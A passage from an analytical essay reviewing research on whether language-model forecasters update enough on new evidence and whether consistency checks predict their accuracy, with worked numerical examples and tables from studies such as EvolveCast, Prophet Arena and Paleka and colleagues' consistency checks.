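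Small steps are correct when news arrives in small pieces. If each signal in the two-signal example were right only two times in three, a perfect forecaster who saw two yes signals in a row would go from 0.5 to 0.667 to 0.8. The sluggish forecaster with α = 0.5, who sees two of the original, stronger yes signals, goes from 0.5 to 0.65 to 0.796. These two streams look almost the same, but the forecasters' expected next steps after the first signal differ. At 0.667, the perfect forecaster has a 5/9 chance of rising to 0.8 and a 4/9 chance of falling back to 0.5, so its next forecast is 0.667 on average. At 0.65, the sluggish forecaster's next forecast is 0.725 on average.

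An evaluator therefore learns little from the size of a forecaster's updates alone. Frequent small updates may even correct for updating too much, since volunteer geopolitical forecasters moved their predictions 20% too much on average.

### Weak news and strong news

Whether people update too little also seems to depend on how informative the news is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, start from the idea that people can usually tell which direction news should move their beliefs, but not how far. If they treat all news as moderately informative, they will overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

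In their first experiment, 500 participants saw a card from one of two decks and estimated which deck it came from. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds, and by changing the mix the researchers could vary how much a single card revealed. Measure the strength S of a signal that is right with probability p by its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). An earlier draft by Augenblick and colleagues estimates that people respond as if the strength were

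0.88 × S^0.76.

The table shows what this formula implies for someone who starts at 50%.

| Signal is right | Correct forecast | Implied forecast | Share of the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 51% | 51.9% | 190% |
| 55% | 55% | 56.5% | 129% |
| 64% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 75.5% | 85% |
| 95% | 95% | 88.1% | 85% |

A typical participant would therefore be mildly sluggish in the two-signal example, with an α of about 0.85 after the first signal. The same person would overreact to signals that were right only 55% of the time. This may explain why underreaction was "by far the dominant direction of bias" in a survey of earlier laboratory work. In the survey's comparable experiments, which used a single signal of this kind, every signal was right at least 60% of the time.

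Card decks are artificial, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning at various points in a game. A basket that gives a team the lead is weak evidence in the first quarter and strong evidence in the last. The fans knew this and changed their estimates more in the last quarter, but not by enough. They overreacted early in the game and began to underreact in the third quarter.

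Prices of options on the S&P 500, a US share index, show the same pattern with far more money at stake. Months before an option expires, a day's news reveals little about the index's final level, yet the probabilities implied by prices keep moving back and forth. In the last two weeks, when news is highly informative, they move no more than the fall in uncertainty justifies, and sometimes less. The total movement over an option's life is too large, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would conclude that traders overreact and would miss the underreaction at the end. Finding it requires testing forecasts made shortly before a question resolves separately from earlier ones.

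## Do language models update enough on new evidence?

Language models often appear to update too little on written news and too much on series of numbers or experimental results. This is somewhat uncertain because several popular measures show whether a model's forecast moves in the right direction but give little information about whether it moves far enough.

### Models against a human crowd

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduced EvolveCast, the most direct test of whether models update enough. The benchmark pairs questions from Metaculus, a website that publishes a running crowd forecast, with news items to make 1,613 cases. The researchers took a new comment under a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for articles from the week before, and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment. Each model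 then answered the question in two separate runs, first with the question's date and no news, and then with the article's date and headline. The researchers compared the difference between the two answers with the change in the crowd's forecast.

The researchers tested six small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). When the models stated a probability each time, the change matched the direction of the crowd's change (up, down or unchanged) in 22% to 35% of cases, compared with 33% for picking a direction at random. When the models were asked only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the best one matched the crowd in 49% of cases. So the models were better at identifying the direction of an update than at adjusting their probabilities to match. However, the larger models strongly favoured "unchanged" in this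 version, which may explain some of their success.

A model that never changed its forecast would match the crowd whenever the crowd's forecast also stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues mention 278 such cases in which one model wrongly answered "up", so a model that never changed its forecast should match the crowd at least 17% of the time. The weakest model that stated probabilities matched the crowd 22% of the time.

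The paper measures the size of updates by the squared difference between the change in the model's forecast and the change in the crowd's. If the crowd's forecast rises by 10 points, a model that keeps its forecast the same and a model that raises its forecast by 20 points get the same error. The six models scored between 0.023 and 0.027. A model that never updated would score the average squared change in the crowd's forecast. The paper doesn't give that figure, so it is unclear whether any of the six did better than never updating.

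Two details of the scoring make size even harder to judge. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't copy a crowd that went from 60% to 65%. Yuan and colleagues also transformed the crowd's probability P before the comparison, using

h = σ(log₂(2P)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

This leaves 50% unchanged but turns 80% into 66%, 20% into 21% and 100% into 73%. Suppose the crowd in the two-signal example moves correctly from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 after the first signal, and let P be its probability of yes. The table shows the squared errors of three forecasters, ignoring the ten-step scale.

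| Forecaster | After a yes signal | After a no signal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, same as the crowd | 0.0187 | 0.0001 | 0.0094 |
| Sluggish (α = 0.5) | 0.0002 | 0.0195 | 0.0098 |
| Constant | 0.0267 | 0.0838 | 0.0552 |

A forecaster that copies the crowd exactly scores barely better than one that updates half as much. The measure can identify the constant forecaster here only because the example lets us calculate the score of a forecast that never changes.

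The comparison may also be unfair to the models. The crowd's change reflects all the news between the question date and the article date, possibly months of it, while the model is given only one headline. A model that weighted the headline correctly would often change its forecast less than the crowd did. Yuan and colleagues also tried giving the models all the earlier news items, but this didn't help and often made the larger models match the direction of the crowd's change less well. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that EvolveCast doesn't control whether the news should raise or lower the forecast, and instead uses single-sentence updates whose direction the researchers fix in advance.

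Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' shifts are "heavily underresponsive". The published scores don't establish this, though it may be true of these models, which were small even by 2025 standards.

### Drift during a model's own reasoning

He and colleagues call the slope of their regression the Martingale Score, and calculating it doesn't require a human crowd. They applied it to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of task: forecasting questions, contested opinions from the discussion forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. They told the model to think critically, told it to hold to its first view, or gave it neither instruction. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instruction. All three exceptions were paper reviews in which the model was told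 to hold to its first view.

The slope averaged 0.037 per reasoning step on forecasting questions, 0.086 on paper reviews and 0.103 on contested opinions. At a slope of 0.037, if one model starts 10 points higher than another, the gap tends to grow by 0.37 points with each step. The pattern was weaker when two copies of a model debated each other. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 debate settings had a negative slope, and none of the slopes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

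The true slopes are probably higher than these, because errors in measuring confidence pull the measured slopes down. If the judging model's estimate of the starting confidence is too high by chance, the measured change will be too low. For example, if starting confidences have a standard deviation of 20 points and the judge makes independent errors of 5 points, a perfect reasoner would get a slope of about −0.06.

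A positive slope doesn't show whether a model updates too little or too much. For the sluggish forecaster, the slope at the second signal is 1 − α, so it is 0.5 when α = 0.5. After a yes signal, its forecast moves from 0.65 to 0.725 on average because it is still catching up with evidence it has already seen. Another forecaster might make the same move by becoming more confident in its first opinion without new evidence. Their slopes would be the same, even though the sluggish forecaster should have moved further at the start and the other shouldn't have moved again. He et al. interpret the drift as entrenchment, meaning that the model increasingly favors its first view. The drift could also occur because the model's first answer made too little use of what it knew.

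As α falls towards zero, the forecasts become nearly constant and the slope rises towards 1, the worst value a sluggish forecaster can get. Yet a fully constant forecaster gets either a slope of zero, which is a perfect score, or an undefined slope.

He et al. say they studied only how a model engages with its own reasoning, and they leave its response to outside evidence for later work. They found that models drift predictably while reasoning, but this doesn't show how models respond to new evidence.

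### Updates that are right except for their size

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compare a model's updates with the ones its own probabilities imply. One of their items is about a speaker's favourite author. They first measure the odds that the model gives to Shakespeare against Jane Austen. They then add the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" and measure the odds again. Separately, they measure how likely the model thinks that sentence is from someone who loves Shakespeare and from someone who loves Austen. By Bayes' rule,

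log(new odds) − log(old odds) = log(likelihood ratio),

where the likelihood ratio divides one of those last two probabilities by the other. The left-hand side is the model's observed update and the right-hand side is the update it should make. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two, over 6,460 comparisons of this sort.

Shrinking every observed update by the same factor doesn't change the correlation, so a model whose updates were all a tenth of the right size could still score a perfect 1. In the two-signal example, that model would go from 0.5 to 0.535 after a yes signal, when the correct forecast is 0.8.

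Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the line relating observed updates to expected ones, which should be 1. The table gives both figures for the largest model they list in each family. The last column shows what a forecaster would predict after one yes signal in the two-signal example if its log odds moved by the correct amount multiplied by the slope.

| Model | Parameters | Coefficient | Slope | Forecast after one yes |
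|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Falcon 3 | 10 billion | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

On this evidence the models update too little, though most of the larger ones come closer to the right amount. But the slopes overstate the problem. A slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, so it falls when updates are erratic as well as when they are small. Dividing each slope by its correlation leaves a ratio between 0.51 and 0.65, so a typical update was more than half the expected size. Imran and colleagues can't fully explain the shortfall, but they suspect it has to do with their evidence sentences, to which the models assigned far lower probabilities than to the authors' names.

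The measure also depends on how strongly the model itself relates the evidence to the question. If a model treats social observers and Jane Austen as unrelated, its expected and actual updates are both zero, so it passes. The coins forecaster passes for the same reason.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) close this gap in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* by using games in which the correct update is known. In one game, a model plays repeated rounds against an opponent of one of two types, and each type picks its moves with known probabilities. A given move should therefore shift the log odds by the same known amount in every round. Sobotka and colleagues asked the models for their beliefs and also estimated those beliefs from the models' internal activity, using a simple statistical method. For Llama 3.1 70B, the internal updates began at about the right size, with a slope near 1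 against the correct updates, and then shrank as the game went on. Similar declines appeared in other games and in Qwen3 and gpt-oss. The correlation between internal and correct updates also fell to less than half its starting value by round 10.

A test with only one piece of news would not detect this decline. The decline also differs from the sluggish forecaster's fault, because α itself falls as evidence accumulates.

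### Prices near the deadline

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tests larger models on real events. It describes Prophet Arena, which collects questions from the betting exchange Kalshi and asks models for new forecasts as the deadline approaches, each halfway between the previous forecast and the close. Every model gets the same search results, which GPT-4o gathered, and the same current market prices. The published results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, 76% of which were about sport.

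Well before the deadline, several leading models had better Brier scores than the market. The market improved faster as the deadline approached and was ahead by the end. With the last three hours left out, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error.

This could be because the models have less information, rather than because they underreact. A trader can watch the match, while the model has only what the search tool found. In terms of the two-signal example, the market price may reflect both signals and the model's forecast only one. Yang and colleagues exclude forecasts from the last three hours because these mostly measure access to live information.

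Yang and colleagues also report that most models avoid extreme probabilities. On outcomes that happened, the models usually gave lower probabilities than the market, and Llama 4 Scout did so even when the market price was close to certainty. But any less informed forecaster will seem too cautious if we look only at outcomes that happened. In the two-signal example, 500 questions end in yes. A forecaster who uses both signals correctly gives those questions an average probability of 0.76, and one who sees only the first signal gives them 0.68, although both are perfectly calibrated. The five models that Yang and colleagues highlight were slightly better calibrated than the market, with average calibration errors of 0.041 to 0.067, compared with 0.069 for the market. Their calibration should have been worse if they had been giving less extreme probabilities than their information justified.

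The best evidence of underreaction in Prophet Arena is that the models did worse than the market near the deadline, even though they were given the market price. A model that copied the price would have tied with the market at every stage, whatever the search tool had missed. The models must therefore have given the price too little weight, at least on the kinds of events that the benchmark covers.

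### Too much movement on numbers and experiments

On series of numbers, the usual finding is overreaction. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, repeated an experiment with human forecasters, using the model Qwen3-32B in place of the people. The model saw 40 past values of a series and forecast the next two, over many rounds. Each series followed the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

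where ε is random noise and ρ sets how much of each value carries over into the next. At ρ = 0 the latest value says nothing about the next one, and at ρ = 1 it is the best available forecast.

Gao and colleagues ran the regression of errors on revisions, in which a negative coefficient b means overreaction. The coefficient was negative for all six values of ρ, from −0.456 at ρ = 0 to −0.260 at ρ = 1. If the model's previous forecast was correct, a b of −0.260 corresponds to an α of about 1.35, so the model moved 35% too far. People in the original experiment also overreacted most when the latest value was least informative. When the model forecast the monthly returns of large American companies from their past returns, it also expected stocks that had recently done well to keep doing well.

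Larger models may do better. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave a version of the same task to models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they class as smaller models, forecast as though each value influenced the next more than it did. The forecasts of the larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true level of influence. Yet Qwen3-32B is newer than all of these and still overreacted, so a later release date doesn't guarantee better updating. Bini and colleagues presented the task with charts, whereas Gao and colleagues used text.

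Language models also overreact to new evidence outside time series. Akke and colleagues had models choose successive batches of experiments to find good biochemical conditions. They estimated the models' beliefs from the written reasoning and, separately, from the experiments the models chose. By both estimates, the models updated more on new data than a rational agent would, so emphatic wording in the reasoning can't explain the result. Neither estimate can represent a belief that one setting works only in combination with another, which may distort the measured size of the effect.

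In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models search the web and estimate 16 US economic figures every hour until the official release. For releases from December 2025 to May 2026, GPT-5 tied with the consensus of professional economists on a score that gives more weight to figures that move share prices. A later test measured how far Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates were from the consensus, in units of each figure's usual surprise (the gap between the official figure and the consensus). Claude's estimates differed from the consensus by 0.97 on average, compared with 0.62 for the official figures, and were on the right side of the consensus in only 38% of cases.

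Whether a departure from the consensus pays depends on both its size and its direction. Suppose every surprise has size s, every departure has size d, and the forecaster picks the right direction with probability q. Compared with repeating the consensus, the average squared error changes by

d² − 2ds(2q − 1).

At q = 0.38 the second term adds to the error, so departures of any size made the forecasts worse on average, though smaller ones would have done less harm. A team of agents built on the same model departed by 0.26 on average, was right 54% of the time and slightly beat the consensus. Under the formula, being right 54% of the time justifies departures of no more than about 0.1, so the team probably did better on the releases that counted most. This overshooting is measured against other forecasters and doesn't show how the model reacted to any particular piece of news.

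The hourly estimates let an evaluator see how a model reacts to new evidence. GPT-5's estimate of annual US inflation for March 2026 stayed around 2.7% until 8 April, then jumped to about 3% within hours, close to the figure published two days later. A report on petrol stocks and the minutes of a Federal Reserve meeting came out around the same time, and both pointed to higher inflation. It is plausible that they caused the jump, but the researchers made this link afterwards and for only one episode.

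Language models may overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people do. That could reconcile these studies. Qwen3-32B overreacted most when the latest number was uninformative, and the models in Prophet Arena seemed to make too little use of nearly conclusive prices. But the studies used different models and tasks. To test the idea, researchers would have to give one model evidence of several known strengths in the same format.

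### Order, bad news and earlier answers

Results for frontier models of late 2026 are mostly about how models combine evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gives models the same pieces of evidence in different orders, which would make no difference to a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule. It measures the effect of evidence in decibans, where 10 decibans multiply the odds by ten. Putting a piece of evidence first changed its effect by about 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.55 for Claude Opus 5, or about 1.5 and 3 percentage points for a model at 50%. These errors are small, but a constant forecaster would make none, so the test doesn't show whether the updates are large enough.

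Order mattered more in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), where models judged a defendant over three rounds of evidence. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of a conviction fell sharply. Weak evidence of guilt should still raise it a little. In the two-signal example, a forecaster at 0.8 should go up to 0.83 after another yes from a signal that is right only 55% of the time. A model that lowers its probability instead seems to be averaging the evidence when it should be adding it up. The drop is partly defensible, since a juror may reasonably take weak evidence as a sign that the prosecution has nothing better.

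Models may also respond differently to good and bad news. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested a range of models on the records of intensive-care patients. The models reacted more to signs that a patient's breathing was getting worse than to matching signs of improvement. Checking only whether a model's α is too low on average would miss this. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 and moves all the way to 0.8 after a yes signal but only to 0.35 after a no has an average forecast of 0.575, an upward drift of 0.075. If yes means that the patient will deteriorate, a model with this drift raises too many alarms, and it would do so even if the average size of its movements were correct.

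Zeng and Zhang also changed the earlier risk estimate shown to a model while keeping the current evidence the same. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. Whether this is too much depends on what the earlier estimate was based on. If it reflected information missing from the current record, the model should give it some weight, and the full 80-point gap would be correct if the new evidence were uninformative. If the current record already contained everything relevant, the earlier estimate should have made no difference. In the patient histories, when seeing its previous judgement changed a model's estimate, the error increased more often than it decreased. This suggests that the models relied too much on their earlier answers.

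### What changes a model's updating

General instructions help little. Telling a model to think critically hardly changed the average Martingale Score, which was 0.072 with the instruction and 0.075 without it. Bini and colleagues found that asking a model to act as a rational investor made its answers only modestly more rational. Zeng and Zhang's prompts didn't restore reliable updating either, and in the trial experiment the order effects persisted even when models were told to follow Bayes' rule. Large models did much better in that experiment when the researchers specified numerically how strongly to weigh the evidence, adjusting by about the right amount. The difficulty may therefore lie less in applying a rule than in knowing how much weight a piece of evidence deserves.

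Further training has a larger effect. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 30,000 examples in which the answer was the mathematically correct forecast. They changed only a small set of added parameters, at a total cost of a few hundred dollars. On new series, the coefficient b shrank to between −0.073 and −0.027, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Share returns have no known correct forecast, so for these they trained the model on the actual returns. It then predicted that recent gains would reverse slightly, as they had in the training data. Both tests used the same format as the training, so the results don't show that the model would also respond better to written news.

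Bayesian teaching, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies a similar idea to conversations. According to He and colleagues, models did not update their beliefs about a user's preferences over several rounds as Bayes' rule requires, so Qiu and colleagues trained them to mimic the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. He and colleagues caution that such remedies tend to need extra machinery, which limits their practical use. The developer also has to know what the ideal reasoner would predict, which nobody knows for most questions about politics or technology.

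Another approach leaves the model unchanged but has it keep a record of its beliefs. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that searches the web in up to ten steps. At each step it rewrites a short record of its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. Murphy tested it on 400 questions from ForecastBench, using a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Keeping the record raised the score by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4 (−0.4).

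These scores measure accuracy, and the improvement may not come from better-sized updates. With the record, repeated runs of the two Gemini models on the same market question agreed much more closely, so the record may mainly reduce noise. The agent can still be erratic. In one run in the paper, it was asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. Its forecast went from 0.5 to 0.05, then to 0.65, stayed there for several inconclusive searches and dropped to 0.28 when submitted. The agent made that last change after rereading what it had already found, without any new search results. The answer was no, and counting the final move to 0, the movement in this stream adds up to 0.78, about three times the 0.25 expected from a consistent forecaster who starts at 50%. A consistent forecaster could easily produce one stream like this by chance, and the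 agent's last change improved the forecast.

Murphy also tried making the agent follow Bayes' rule explicitly. A model rated how typical each set of search results would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and a formula turned the ratings into an update:

log(final odds) = log(starting odds) + w × (sum of the log ratios of the ratings).

On 80 questions, the best version of the formula had a Brier score of 0.117, compared with 0.088 for Murphy's ordinary agent and 0.136 for the starting forecasts alone. The best weight w in that version, chosen on the same questions, was 0.35, which discounts the rated evidence by about two thirds. For some simpler versions, the best weight was 0.05 or zero.

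One reason for such a discount is that search results repeat each other. If both yes signals in the two-signal example report the same poll, a forecaster who counts them separately arrives at 0.941, but the poll justifies only 0.8. A forecaster who applies a weight of one half arrives at exactly 0.8 and isn't being sluggish.

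## Are more consistent forecasters more accurate in practice?

More consistent forecasters are usually more accurate. This tendency held in three comparisons of AI forecasters, although a forecaster that knew nothing could have ranked first for consistency in each one. The link probably holds because nobody had tried to make these forecasters consistent. When developers do try, accuracy doesn't reliably improve.

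### Which checks track accuracy

Paleka and colleagues ran the first broad test, on 15 forecasters built from eight language models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended. The table shows how strongly the forecasters' violations correlated with their Brier scores. It measures violations by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

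| Check | Always answering 50% | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | Fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | Fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| But | Fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And | Passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | Passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | Passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AndOr | Passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| ExpEvidence | Passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
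| Or | Passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

An always-50% forecaster fails three of the ten checks, including Cond and CondCond, the two that track accuracy best. On the news questions, the three checks it fails have an average correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.03 for the seven it passes. An evaluator who relied on Cond and CondCond would therefore catch the simplest kind of trivial consistency, but would miss the coins forecaster, which passes both.

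These figures are rough. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, because forecasters that were bad at everything would have made the link between consistency and accuracy look stronger than it was. That left at most 14, several of which shared the same underlying model. With 14 forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.8, and −0.36 isn't distinguishable from zero. The coins forecaster scores exactly 0.25, so it would not have been excluded, and it would have ranked first on consistency.

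Better models may also be both more consistent and more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. They correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and found correlations of 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Consistency correlated somewhat more strongly with the Brier scores than MMLU error rates did, but with so few forecasters the difference could be due to chance.

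### Random error and missing knowledge

Consistency can predict accuracy without measuring knowledge if forecasters differ mainly in how much random error they make. Suppose a forecaster in the two-signal example has seen the first signal, but each of its answers is randomly 10 percentage points too high or too low. Its Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.17, and half the time its forecasts for yes and no add up to 80% or 120% instead of 100%. With errors of 20 points, the score rises to 0.20 and the totals that miss 100% become 60% and 140%.

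The Negation check would therefore rank forecasters perfectly by accuracy if they differed only in random error, but it would give them all the same score if they differed only in which signals they had read. Consistency scores should predict accuracy best when forecasters have the same information and some use it more carefully than others.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 more recent models under such conditions. They gave each model a share's last 60 daily returns and divided the next day's return into four possible ranges, with boundaries at zero and one standard deviation either side. They asked separately for the probability of each of the 14 combinations of ranges. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the stake, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Differences in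 coherence were statistically significant for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 for differences in Brier score.

An always-50% forecaster would do badly here, because its forecasts for the four ranges would add up to 200%. By the same measure, a bettor could guarantee a profit of 25% against it, more than against any of the 15 models. But a forecaster that ignored the share's history and always gave the four ranges their bell-curve probabilities of 16%, 34%, 34% and 16% would be perfectly coherent and come first. If returns followed the bell curve, its Brier score would be about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. Next-day returns are so hard to predict that the models had little chance to show any knowledge beyond these probabilities.

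Memorization may also have strengthened the correlation. Some of the models' training data ran past the dates in the test, and a model that had memorized the returns would be both accurate and coherent.

Coherence also depends on the prompt. The open model GPT-OSS-120B made much less coherent forecasts when the prompt named the company and added a news headline, even though this gave it more information. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed almost all of the incoherence. A comparison between models is therefore fair only if every model gets the same prompts.

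### FutureSearch's nine agents

FutureSearch compared nine AI agents that researched 1,430 resolved questions using a frozen copy of the web. It measured inconsistency by how far its AI reviewer had to move the forecasts to make them consistent. The most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, was also the most accurate, and its forecasts had to move 0.96 percentage points per question. Forecasts from the least consistent and least accurate agent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, had to move 2.04 points. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. With only nine agents, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.4, and several agents were versions of the same model.

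Consistency separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for the Brier score. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) suggests why a company would want a measure that separates more pairs. With about 1,800 questions, FutureSearch could measure the difference between two systems to within about 0.003, but two leading agents differed by only 0.0005. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so measuring a gap that small would take around 65,000 questions, at about a dollar per forecast.

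However, separating more pairs of agents doesn't make consistency a better measure of accuracy. Consistency scores are more precise than accuracy scores because they don't depend on outcomes, which involve a lot of luck. Average answer length would probably also separate most pairs, though it isn't a measure of accuracy.

FutureSearch also scored the forecasts after the reviewer had repaired them. All nine agents improved, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant. The less consistent agents generally gained more. Most of the questions had no related questions to compare, so the reviewer left their forecasts unchanged. The average gain on the forecasts it did change was 0.0048.

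The result calls for caution, partly because FutureSearch has a commercial interest in it. The company sells forecasting, and *The shared world model behind every forecast* presents the repair step as a feature of the company's product. The measure also relies on the reviewer's judgement, so the size of the repairs partly reflects how far an agent's forecasts are from the reviewer's opinions. If the reviewer is a good forecaster, agents that agree with it will tend to be accurate whether or not they are consistent. FutureSearch could test this by having the reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the related ones. If the size of those revisions predicted accuracy equally well, consistency would not be the explanation.

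FutureSearch makes an exception for the useless agent that answers 50% to everything, but it thinks frontier agents' individual forecasts are reasonable enough for the measure to work. That seems right for agents built to be accurate.

### Near-certainty passes too

Trivial consistency occurs in real models. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured a Qwen model's confidence in its answers to factual questions. In one method, they asked the model how likely its answer was to be right, and it nearly always gave a figure near 100%. In another, they sampled 16 answers and used the share that agreed as the measure of confidence.

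The stated confidence figures looked far more consistent than the agreement figures but were much less useful. On two-step questions, a model should never be more confident in the whole answer than in the second step alone when it is given the right answer to the first. The stated figures broke this rule 4.9% of the time, compared with 31% for the agreement figures. But correct answers received higher agreement figures than wrong ones 83% of the time, compared with 56% for the stated figures, where 50% is chance.

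The stated figures did well because multiplying probabilities near 1 gives a result near 1. A forecaster that is nearly certain of everything therefore passes Cond and CondCond, the two checks that tracked accuracy best in 2024. A forecaster that gives every event a 1% chance passes nine of the ten checks by Paleka and colleagues' thresholds and fails only Negation. The Qwen model failed a similar check. Its stated confidence in the different answers to one question should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by about 500 percentage points on average.

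### Making forecasts consistent on purpose

The comparisons so far measured unmodified forecasters. Paleka and colleagues also built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that makes another forecaster more consistent. For each question, it writes a related one, such as the negation, and asks the original forecaster both. It then returns the forecast that would result if a trader bet on the two answers until they no longer conflicted. If the original forecaster gives an event 50% and its negation 60%, the second answer implies 40% for the event, and the program returns about 45%.

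They applied it to GPT-4o-mini, targeting one or two checks at a time. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds.

| Targeted check | Violation of that check | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and Paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
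| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |

Every version became more consistent on the checks it targeted, but two of the four became less accurate. Targeting Negation cut violations of that check by almost 90% but more than doubled violations of Cond. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Targeting Paraphrase may have helped because averaging several answers to the same question reduces random error. Targeting Negation may have done harm because the model systematically misjudges negated questions, and averaging spreads that error to the original question.

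The average over all ten checks still ranked the five versions in almost the same order as the Brier score did. This result is only suggestive, because it comes from five versions of one forecaster, but it fits the idea that a check loses its value mainly when someone optimises for it. An evaluator could therefore keep some checks secret from the developer. Secret checks would expose a forecaster that had learned to pass particular checks, but not one that passes them all, like the coins forecaster.

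Training for accuracy seems to improve consistency somewhat. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested the model Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions, using Paleka and colleagues' checks on events up to 2028. The training didn't target consistency, yet the guaranteed betting profit fell by 15%. It fell by 75% on the And check but rose on the Negation check. By the other measure, which allows for random error, violations fell by only 4%.

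Training for temporal consistency has had mixed results. *From Drift to Coherence* trained models using the later prediction as a fixed target. Accuracy on common-sense questions stayed at 77% to 78%, so the training hadn't made the models discard learned information. But calibration didn't always improve. On a set of science questions, the original model's calibration error was 0.125. The trained model's was either 0.194 or 0.085, depending on how many of its own earlier answers the prompt included.

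### Forecasts too distant to grade

FutureSearch argues that consistency is the best signal available for forecasts that nobody can grade in time, such as those about events 30 years away. It says consistent but wrong forecasts are hard to produce, because each must be defensible on its own and their errors must fit together. I think this underestimates how easily one false assumption can produce such errors. An agent that wrongly expects a long recession will give consistent but wrong forecasts for unemployment, interest rates and house prices. Such assumptions probably matter more in 30-year forecasts than in 30-day ones.

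Paleka and colleagues' warning about training for consistency is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. For example, if the forecaster with random errors of 10 points halves every forecast's distance from 50%, it reports around 65% instead of 80%, and the gap between its yes and no total and 100% also halves. Yet its Brier score worsens from 0.17 to 0.185.

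The two positions are compatible as long as evaluators measure consistency without optimising for it. But FutureSearch is adding consistency to its regular evaluations, and a developer who keeps whichever version of an agent scores best on consistency is optimising for it, even without training on it.

To settle how much this matters, developers could make many versions of an agent, choose the most consistent ones without looking at outcomes, and then score all the versions on resolved questions. If the chosen versions were more accurate, and choosing from a larger pool increased their advantage, FutureSearch's argument would hold even when agents are selected for consistency. If consistency kept improving as the pool grew while accuracy stalled or fell, Paleka and colleagues' warning would apply to choosing agents as well as to training them.

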